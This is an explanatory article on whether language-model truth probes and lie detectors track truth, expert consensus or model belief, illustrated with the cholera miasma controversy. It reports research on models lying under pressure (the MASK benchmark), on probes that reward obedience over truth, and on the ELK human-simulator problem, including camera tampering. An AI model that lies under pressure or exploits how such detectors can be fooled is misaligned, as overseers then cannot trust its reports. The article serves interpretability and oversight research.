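# Do Language Models Represent What Authorities Say Separately from What Is True?

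## The question and the measurements used to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and since about 2022 researchers have found patterns in those numbers that separate true sentences from false ones. Many describe such a pattern as the model's internal representation of truth, and some want to use it to build lie detectors. But in nearly all the data behind these findings, the true sentences are also the ones that experts and reference works endorse, so the pattern could track either what is true or what authorities say is true.

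What authorities say and what is true can differ, as they did for cholera. In the early 1850s most British medical authorities held that the disease spread through miasma, foul air from rotting matter. The London physician John Snow thought it spread through water contaminated with sewage. During the 1854 epidemic he compared houses that bought their water from two different companies, often on the same streets. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the company that drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, and 37 for the company that drew its water upstream. In 1855 a committee of the General Board of Health considered his explanation of one outbreak and saw no reason to accept it. Later evidence, including Robert Koch's identification of the bacterium in the 1880s, showed that Snow was right.

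Suppose a model processes the sentence "Cholera spreads through foul air." A signal that tracks truth should read "false" wherever the sentence appears, but a signal that tracks expert opinion depends on which experts count. Today's experts reject the claim, so both signals should read "false" when the sentence appears alone. They might differ when it appears in a medical report from 1850. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of material when it had models play a Victorian miasmatist, a Ptolemaic astronomer and thirteen other characters whose views contradict the facts.

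### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds an update to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the information at a single position. All the numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Information flows only forward through the text, so the vector at the end of a statement is the first that can reflect the whole statement. Studies of truth usually take their measurements there.

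A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this vector into a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the residual-stream vector, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers, and *b* is a constant. Researchers run labelled statements through the model, record *h* for each, and choose *w* and *b* so that statements labelled true score high and the others low. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies. A quicker method, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average vector for statements labelled false from the average for those labelled true. People call the result of either method a truth direction, although the labels are the only information about truth that either method uses.

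The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every true statement above every false one gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

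Unlike probing, steering changes the model's activations as it runs. The experimenter picks a direction *v* and a strength α, replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, and observes the output. If adding a truth direction makes the model label false statements as true, the direction has some causal influence on its answers.

### Decoding a property is not showing that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that anything later in the network depends on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and that a probe can also succeed by detecting another feature that correlates with the labels.

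Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe detects in Google's Gemma-2-9B with what affects the model's answers when it is instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 component features and ranked these twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top hundred of each ranking shared only twelve features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1 percent for 16 random ones. The flips were overwhelmingly from True to False, whichever answer was correct, so even the features that affected the answers acted more as a bias towards one word than as a control on honesty.

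The best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness, steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference of averages, while probing worked best with a correction for how much statements vary for other reasons. That correction helps a classifier ignore noise, but it may not correspond to anything the model does.

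Steering also has limits as a test. Barez and colleagues note that one push can disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another. A more important problem here is that steering can show that a model uses a representation without identifying what it represents. If a model answered questions using an internal estimate of what experts think, steering along that estimate would flip its answers just as steering along a real truth representation would.

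In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use an analogy to distinguish a readout from a belief. A forecaster relies entirely on stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong, and so predicts the opposite of each tip. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's tips, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. In this analogy, the probe is the forecaster and the model is the uncle. Levinstein and Herrmann also borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can be wrong.

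### Five things the signal might track

*Truth* is whether a claim fits the facts. Facts can affect a language model's activations only through text. A signal in those activations therefore tracks truth if it follows the facts wherever the model has enough evidence to infer them, including where authorities deny them.

*The model's belief* is whatever internal state it relies on when it answers and reasons about a claim. A belief can be false, so measuring belief is different from measuring truth, and labels chosen by researchers measure belief only indirectly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that standard probes, which are fitted to true/false labels, may reflect the labelling choices and must classify claims as true or false even when the model has no information about them.

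*Expert consensus* is what most relevant experts believe at a given date, which can differ from popular belief. A *human simulator* is a readout that reports human opinion instead of the model's own conclusion.

*Source prestige* is how authoritative the person, institution or text behind a claim is taken to be. It depends on the endorsement, so the same claim can have high source prestige in one prompt and none in another.

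*Plausibility* here means the probability the model assigns to the text, and of the five it is the easiest to separate from truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) separates them using the word "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", Meta's LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Across the paper's negated Spanish translations, truth and text probability correlated at −0.89. The paper acknowledges that its statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe.

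Each pair of candidates comes apart on some claim:

| Pair | Claim and setting | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and belief | "The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%", put to a model that consistently gives another figure | True, but the model believes otherwise |
| Truth and consensus | "Cholera spreads through foul air", in 1850 | False, but most experts endorsed it |
| Truth and prestige | "Paris is in France", from an anonymous forum post | True, but the source has no standing |
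| Truth and plausibility | "The city of Paris is not in France" | False, but likely as text once the first words are in place |
| Belief and consensus | "Male platypuses are venomous", put to a model that consistently denies it | Zoologists agree on it, but the model believes otherwise |
| Belief and prestige | "Vitamin C prevents colds", credited to the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, put to a model that still answers no | Eminent source, but the model does not believe it |
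| Belief and plausibility | "7 + 6 = 11", after a run of answers that a scoring rule rewards for being wrong | Likely as the next answer, but the model believes 13 |
| Consensus and prestige | "HIV does not cause AIDS", credited to the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis | Eminent source, but experts reject it |
| Consensus and plausibility | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | Every Spanish scholar agrees, but hardly anyone would write it |
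| Prestige and plausibility | "An apple a day keeps the doctor away", from an anonymous account | Very likely text, but the source has no standing |

Levinstein and Herrmann list possibilities beyond these five that would fit the usual training data equally well, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online, is socially acceptable to assert, or appears in textbooks.

For the question of authority, the central contrast is between truth and endorsement by experts. Crossing them gives four cells, here filled with claims about cholera as they stood in 1855:

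| | Most experts endorsed it | Most experts rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Cholera can kill a healthy adult within a day | Cholera spreads through contaminated water |
| **False** | Cholera spreads through foul air | Cholera is never fatal |

The deadliness claims are agreeing items, on which consensus and truth coincide. The claims about air and water are conflicting items, and only these can be used to distinguish a truth signal from a consensus signal. If the same four sentences are judged by what doctors believe today, none of them is a conflicting item, because doctors now accept the water claim and reject the foul-air claim. The subject is hard to study in practice because a researcher has to know that the experts are wrong to label an item as conflicting, and by the time anyone can show that, the experts have usually changed their minds.

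Some evidence comes from the bottom row of the table. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from statements they also considered false. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of an ordinary truth probe, so a model can represent "people then believed this" separately from whatever the truth probe measures. The result doesn't show whether the truth probe tracks the facts or present-day consensus, because the two agree on those statements.

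### How a consensus probe scores 95 percent

In a test set of 1,000 claims, half true and half false, expert consensus might match the truth on 950 (the agreeing items) and contradict it on 50 (the conflicting items). A probe that perfectly detects expert consensus and nothing else would get every agreeing item right and every conflicting item wrong, for an accuracy of 95 percent. Its AUROC would also be 0.95 if the conflicting items were split evenly between true and false. A probe that detects truth but errs at random on one claim in twenty would get the same overall scores, but it would still score about 95 percent on the conflicting items, where the consensus probe would score zero. If the test set had no conflicting items, as is nearly the case for lists of cities and chemical elements, the consensus probe would score 100 percent and look like the better truth detector.

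*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of masking when testing whether a model's activations hold private information about whether its own answer will be correct. On full test sets, probes on a different model's activations usually predicted this about as well as probes on the model's own, which suggested that there was no such private information. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. When the researchers scored the same probes only where two models differed, each model's own activations gave a small but consistent advantage of around 5 percent on factual questions, and none in mathematics. They did not retrain the probes on these disagreements, because a probe trained there could have learned to predict whether the other model was correct and reverse the result. Tests of truth against consensus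 have the same problem, since a probe trained only on conflicting items can succeed by detecting consensus and reversing it.

A lie detector's score can fall sharply when a correlation in its training data breaks. Von Klinski and colleagues took a probe trained on nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest responses and applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, where it reached an AUROC of 0.906 on the role-play answers. They then built arithmetic questions on which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. On these questions the same probe scored 0.032, meaning it almost always ranked wrong answers as more truthful than correct ones. The truthful responses in its training data had presumably also been the obedient ones, so no score on similar data could have shown whether the probe had learned truthfulness or obedience.

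### Honesty and truthfulness

A speaker is truthful when what they say is true, and honest when they say what they believe. A physician in 1850 who believed foul air caused cholera and said so was honest but untruthful. A colleague who shared that belief but told patients that contaminated water caused it would have been truthful but dishonest.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and count that belief as accurate if it matches the facts. To test honesty, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers. Across 27 models of that period,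 accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Lie detection requires measuring what a model believes, because a detector that tracked truth would flag every honest mistake as a lie, and one that tracked consensus would flag honest dissent. Current datasets seldom show which of the three a detector tracks. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, define lying relative to the assistant's default belief but discard every question on which that belief is false, so belief and truth coincide on all the remaining questions.

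A probe and a model's answer can disagree without the model lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that most such disagreements in two early models arose where the probe or the model was unsure. The probe and the model often contradicted each other confidently on only one of three datasets, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

### Deferring to experts and recording what they said

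A signal of belief ought to follow the experts most of the time, so a link between a truth signal and expert opinion is not always a defect. Londoners in 1855 who had no mortality figures and trusted the Board of Health would reasonably have believed the foul-air theory. Language models are in that position on most subjects, because nearly everything they contain about medicine or history comes from someone's testimony.

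Testimony can leave someone with only a record of what was said, or with a belief that it is true. A clerk at the Board who copied out its findings while siding with Snow had an accurate record of the official view but did not share it. The householder who trusted the Board believed its findings, so he would have aired the rooms and gone on drinking the water. The equivalent check on a model is to ask it how to protect a household from cholera, without mentioning the Board. A record of the testimony is enough to report what the Board concluded, but a belief also affects the advice.

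*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. The researchers gave models a premise marked as correct or incorrect, followed by a hypothesis that depended on it, and tracked the probe's reading of the hypothesis. Changing the label should change the reading if a model takes assertions at face value, but not if it relies on its own view of the premise. The readings responded to context, though irrelevant sentences often moved them as well. Shifting a premise's representation along the probe's direction also shifted the reading of the hypothesis, which suggests that the models use the assessment in later inferences instead of merely storing it. However, the premises had no named source, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

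Deference to experts and mere tracking of consensus should produce different results once the model has evidence of its own. For example, the model could be given the Board's verdict together with Snow's figures for the two water companies, 315 deaths against 37. If the signal reflects a belief based on trust in experts, the figures should be able to change it. If the signal only records what the Board said, it should stay the same, because the figures don't change what the Board said.

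## Theory: why a model might encode truth, human opinion or both

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text, without labels showing which sentences are true. If its activations still contain a signal for truth, this is most likely because tracking truth helps it predict text.

Representing truth could help a model predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and uses a very small model to test whether this incentive is enough to produce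 a truth direction.

### A one-layer model that learns to separate true from false

Each training text consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute. A true text might be "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, the researchers' program draws both at random, which might give "capital of France, Tokyo, nationality of Churchill, Peruvian".

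The first attribute therefore tells the model what to expect of the second. After "Paris" it can be almost certain of "British", and after "Tokyo" it should spread its bets over every attribute. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge every time, giving the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If there are many possible attributes, using the first pair saves on average

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

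bits of prediction error per text. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, so the incentive is weak in a mostly accurate corpus but disappears only if every text is true.

The model's single layer transforms each token so far with a matrix that stores the facts, then averages the results. For the subject France, the matrix adds a component that predicts "Paris" and subtracts a component for France. For the attribute Paris, it adds the component for France and subtracts the one that predicts "Paris". These contributions cancel when a text pairs France with Paris, but when it pairs France with Tokyo, four components remain and the resulting vector is longer.

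A linear probe cannot detect this extra length directly, because the leftovers point in different directions for different facts. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length, makes it detectable. Suppose the vector at the first attribute always contains one component for the token and one that marks its position, each of size 1, and that a false text adds four leftovers of size ½. The vector's length is √2 in a true text and √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 in a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the position marker is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in every true text and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in every false one, so a probe that reads only this marker separates them perfectly. The same rescaling reduces prediction error by sharpening the model's next prediction after a true pair and flattening it after a false one.

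Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model in full, on 512 subjects with 99 percent of the texts true. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near-certainty even when the first was wrong. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and at about the same time the model stopped confidently predicting correct answers in false texts. The direction emerged later when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, and did not emerge when all of them were. Small transformers trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where someone works, went through the same two phases.

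Large pretrained models behave as the hypothesis predicts, but apparently through a different mechanism. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a test sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering along the truth direction raised its probability again. At step 3,000 of its training, Pythia-6.9B, an open model, completed 24 percent of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.59. By step 80,000 the figures were 82 percent and 0.80. Memorisation and the truth signal grew together for most of training. The signal built up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation created it.

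Models may not progress steadily from what sounds true to what is true, either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3 models labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Accuracy repeatedly rose and collapsed between saved versions of the same model, even late in pretraining. On these claims, the truth differs from popular belief but matches expert opinion, so the models could equally have been swinging between popular belief and expert consensus.

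### Does the signal follow the claim or its source?

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "true" in the four-part texts means only that an attribute is the one that usually follows its subject. If most training texts had paired cholera with foul air, the matrix would have stored "foul air", and a text that paired cholera with contaminated water would have looked false.

Learning to predict text might still lead a model to favour a correct answer over an equally common wrong one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a percentage of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible errors. A model that only reproduced frequencies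 would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8 percent, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed close to 50. However, one false rule of a different design produced a score of 55.6 percent.

Scattered errors are hard to predict, which gives the correct answer an advantage, but a consistent false system can be as easy to learn as the truth. Mistaken expert consensus is usually consistent. A physician who accepted the miasma theory could use it to work out what to say about drains, marshes and sickrooms, and so could a model. Real training text also contains evidence against such theories, such as Snow's counts of cholera deaths. A model that has to predict mortality tables as well as medical opinion benefits somewhat from learning the theory that cholera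 spreads through water. Krestnikov's main experiments included no such independent evidence, so they show only what models learn from prediction without it.

A second ambiguity is whether the model represents the truth of a statement or the reliability of its source. The two always coincide, because each four-part text is either accurate throughout or random throughout. It is the source's reliability that helps prediction, because the model uses the truth of the first statement to infer which kind of text it is processing.

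Ravfogel and colleagues argue that falsehoods cluster in natural text too, citing a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. About 2 percent of the events with a definite label were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the collection, reports that annotators were told to judge only from the text and ignore outside knowledge. An accurate report that a ceasefire did not happen would therefore count as false, and a mistaken report that it did would count as true. The figures show that articles mentioning one non-event tend to mention others, not that errors cluster.

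The same incentive can lead a model to represent who wrote a text even when truth plays no part. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes one set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a linear probe on the network's activations could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. Starting the network from the average state for the first type made it write that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the articles marked either set as correct, and the network only had to infer the type of author.

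The two readings lead to different predictions when a reliable text contains an error. Suppose a careful encyclopedia article says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A signal for the statement should drop at that sentence and recover at the next true one, while a signal for the source should fall only a little and stay slightly lower afterwards. Expert mistakes are a harder case because they appear in texts that are otherwise accurate. A medical report from 1855 could give the symptoms and death toll correctly, and a source signal would then stay high throughout, even at the sentence that wrongly blames foul air for the disease.

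A model may well represent both what is true and what authorities say, since one way to judge a source is to check its statements against stored facts. But those facts are the claims most common in the training text, so even the model's signal for whether a statement is true could follow a consensus.

### The human simulator

The way people train a readout is another reason to expect confusion between truth and opinion. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planning program then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model may represent the tampering internally, because that helps it predict the footage, but nobody can see the tampering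 in the footage.

Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond. To find out whether the model represents the diamond as safe, engineers train a second network, the reporter, to read the model's activations and answer "Is the diamond safe?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. One reporter that would do well on these cases is a *direct translator*, which answers according to the model's own representation of the diamond. Another is a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude.

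| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera | A diamond | Gone | Safe |

If training covers only the first two cases, both reporters get every answer right. If it accidentally includes some examples of the third, people will label them "safe", and training will favour the simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem for chatbots, where training on questions whose answers people know does not favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

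The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the details of the model's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore most of those details. In *ELK prize results*, the centre replied that a simulator could use the details to choose at random among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary a great deal without revealing anything the model had worked out.

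A truth probe is also a reporter trained on labels that people supply. Unlike the reporter in the example, a linear probe is too simple to simulate a person. It can only read off what the model has already computed, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model itself represents what people would say. Representing this would help a model predict human writing, which is what it is trained to do.

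### Would a stronger model add a belief of its own?

Contrast-consistent search is a method for finding truth-like directions without labels. One of its inventors, Collin Burns, suggested in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". He expected much stronger models to represent their own view as well. In his argument, a model is given a list of questions that it can answer but no human can, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue the list with more correct answers. To do so, it has to recognize that the answers so far are correct, which it cannot work out from human opinion.

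Burns also expected a model to have few truth-like signals. A model might often need to compute whether a claim is true and whether people would think so, but it would seldom need to compute what Bill Gates would think. Researchers could list the candidates by searching for signals that are consistent with simple logic, such as having opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns guessed that between two and eight would remain, and thought that even a thousand would be manageable.

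Burns proposed picking out the model's belief from this list by looking at questions that no human can answer. A signal for human opinion should sit near 50/50 on these questions, because people don't know the answers, while a signal for the model's belief should lean strongly one way or the other. Burns noted that a third signal, for what a deceptive AI would say, might also lean strongly and would need a separate test.

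Burns's test works only on questions that people recognize as unanswered. In 1855 nobody could have proved how cholera spread, but a signal that tracked medical opinion would still have been confident that foul air was to blame, and researchers using the test would have mistaken that signal for the model's own belief. The test can therefore rule out a signal that stays near 50/50 when people have no view, but not one that repeats experts' confident errors. To rule that out, researchers need items on which expert opinion and the truth differ. A reading near 50/50 is also ambiguous, because the model may not know the answer.

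Paul Christiano, the Alignment Research Center report's first author, agreed that a strong predictor would continue the list correctly but was less sure that its knowledge would be easy to read. If a model understands something that people don't, it may have no simple internal label saying that an English sentence about it is true. Reading out the truth might then be no simpler than reading out whatever answer scores best in training. He still thought a simple readout would more likely than not work, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the chance that it would work, perhaps after changes to the prompt or training, at 75 to 80 percent. If Christiano's worry is right, linear probes could find no confident signal even in a model that answers such questions correctly, so their failure would not show that the model had no belief.

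Other critics doubted that the list of signals would be short. Language models can play almost any character, so a strong one might hold a truth-like signal for each of hundreds of worldviews. Logical consistency would not narrow these down much. If a model stores ten unrelated facts along ten separate directions, a readout can label each fact true or false independently and still give every statement and its negation opposite labels. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such readouts, and only one gets all ten facts right. Real models probably store beliefs in larger bundles, such as the views of a political party, but combining bundles multiplies the possibilities in the same way. On this view, searches without labels should find many signals that agree on capital cities and disagree on politics, and several may give confident answers to questions where no human knows the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues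 found nearly perpendicular directions for period beliefs and for truth, which shows that a model can hold at least two signals but is consistent with either a short list or a long one.

The most sweeping objection is that a model with only pretraining contains nothing except simulated humans. The nearest thing to its own knowledge would be pooled human opinion, weighted by the evidence. Its middle layers would compute this opinion, and its later layers would adjust it to suit the supposed speaker. The model could have beliefs of its own only after further training made it a consistent assistant. If so, no signal in a purely pretrained model should go beyond what people believe, and comparing the same model before and after assistant training should show a difference.

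However, predicting what people write often requires facts that none of them believe. Suppose a story says that some children expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has secretly eaten them all. The next sentence depends on the cookies being gone, whatever the children think. A defender of the simulated-humans view conceded that a large enough model could discover things in its training data that no person had noticed, if they helped with prediction. The remaining objection is that such a discovery need not belong to the model as a whole. Andreas similarly argues that a model trained on authors who disagree has beliefs only for the particular author it is imitating at the time. On that account, a signal could follow Snow's figures when the model continues a modern textbook and the Board of Health's verdict when it continues an official report from 1855.

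## Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements

Most searches for a truth signal use short sentences that are indisputably true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Researchers choose them because they are easy to label correctly. These sentences have helped rule out several simple explanations of what a truth probe detects, including that it detects how probable the text is. They are much less useful for separating truth from expert consensus.

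### Two ways to find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark introduced the mass-mean probe in 2023, using Meta's LLaMA-13B. In symbols, its direction is

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

Here *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ are the average vectors for statements labelled true and false, and the probe gives a new statement with vector *h* the score *θ* · *h*. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, adjusts the probe's weights step by step to make the probability it assigns to the correct labels as high as possible.

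The two methods can find different directions in the same data. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first and falsehood subtracts 1. Long sentences add 2 to both numbers and short ones subtract 2 from both, and sentence length is unrelated to truth.

| | Long sentence | Short sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| **False** | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). This is the direction in which truth moves the activation, but it classifies badly, because the long false sentence scores 2 and the short true one −2. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out length and gives every true sentence a score of 1 and every false one −1. It classifies perfectly but points 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

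Marks and Tegmark score new statements of the same kind as the training data with *θ* · Σ⁻¹*h*, where the matrix Σ describes how the numbers vary together among statements with the same label. The Σ⁻¹ correction turns (2, 0) almost into (1, −1). For other kinds of statement they use plain *θ*, since a correction fitted to one dataset may not suit another. Plain mass-mean probes transferred slightly better on average than logistic regression.

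### Transfer between topics and the likelihood control

The main datasets contain 1,496 sentences about the locations of cities, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and several thousand comparisons such as "Seventy-six is larger than fifty-five". Probes trained only on the number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 92 percent accuracy, so they must have learned something that isn't specific to numbers. Adding the direction a probe had learned to the model's activations also changed the model's true/false answers.

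The probes might still have been detecting plausible text. To check, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. They trained probes to distinguish the two endings, then tested them on the factual statements. These likelihood probes beat chance on some datasets but did poorly overall. They were especially weak on negated sentences, where the more likely text is often false, and on number comparisons, where likelihood and truth are almost unrelated. For example, LLaMA-13B gives "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

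This rules out plausibility as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out consensus, because any Spanish teacher would accept the sentences labelled true and reject the rest. The number comparisons narrow the options a little. Few books state that seventy-six is larger than fifty-five, so the probe is unlikely to depend on a stored record of someone saying so. It could still depend on an estimate of what an educated person would accept.

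### Why the word "not" reversed some probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an earlier truth probe that used a small neural network instead of a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for a larger LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probe classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

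Marks and Tegmark suggested an explanation. Suppose the model represents truth along a direction *t*, and represents whether the city and the country are associated along a perpendicular direction *a*.

| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | *t* + *a* |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −*t* − *a* |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | *t* − *a* |
| Paris is not in France | False | −*t* + *a* |

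A mass-mean probe trained on the first two sentences finds the direction 2(*t* + *a*). It gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 2(|*t*|² − |*a*|²), which is positive only if the truth signal is stronger than the association. If the association is stronger, the probe gets every negated sentence backwards, and if the two are equally strong, it cannot separate negated sentences at all. Training on all four sentences gives 2*t*, because the association cancels out. This fits Marks and Tegmark's results for LLaMA-13B. The directions for affirmative and negated city sentences were roughly at right angles, as they would be if the two signals were equally strong, and training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

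The balance between the two signals changes across the model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities separated true from false almost perfectly in other affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the same probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC near 0), and did well only from the middle layers on. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, and a general direction that does not reverse accounted for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and after that the general direction was dominant. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that models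 represent truth in a two-dimensional space made up of these directions, but they had examined only layer 12.

The model also seems to matter, since layers alone don't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Their probes used the last few layers of the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probed each model at a single layer. For the 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come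 from the choice of layer.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attributed the earlier failures to the probes instead of the models, because new probes trained on the negated statements showed no loss of accuracy. But if every sentence contains "not", a probe can classify them all by detecting whether the things mentioned are associated and reversing the answer. It would succeed even if the model never computed whether the negated sentence was true.

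The same algebra shows why negation cannot settle whether a probe tracks truth or consensus. Suppose the model also represents expert acceptance, along a third direction *c*. Truth and expert acceptance agree for all four sentences about Paris, so *c* always has the same sign as *t*, and a probe trained on all four finds the direction 2(*t* + *c*). "Paris is not in Japan" separates truth from association, but experts accept it as readily as "Paris is in France". A false claim that experts endorse would have the activation −*t* + *c* and the score 2(|*c*|² − |*t*|²). If the consensus signal were stronger than the truth signal, a probe that handled every negation correctly would still label this claim true.

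### Combined statements, questions and supplied passages

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on more complicated text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to those joined by "or" on some topics. They also transferred to exam questions from 57 subjects, where they outperformed probes trained on the exam questions. When the researchers replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Pretraining therefore creates the signal that the probes detect, but this result doesn't show what the signal represents.

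The probes were useful on trivia questions, but far from perfect. The model answered 55 percent of the questions correctly. The probe accepted about 80 percent of its answers, and 64 percent of those were correct. This implies that only about a fifth of the answers it rejected were correct.

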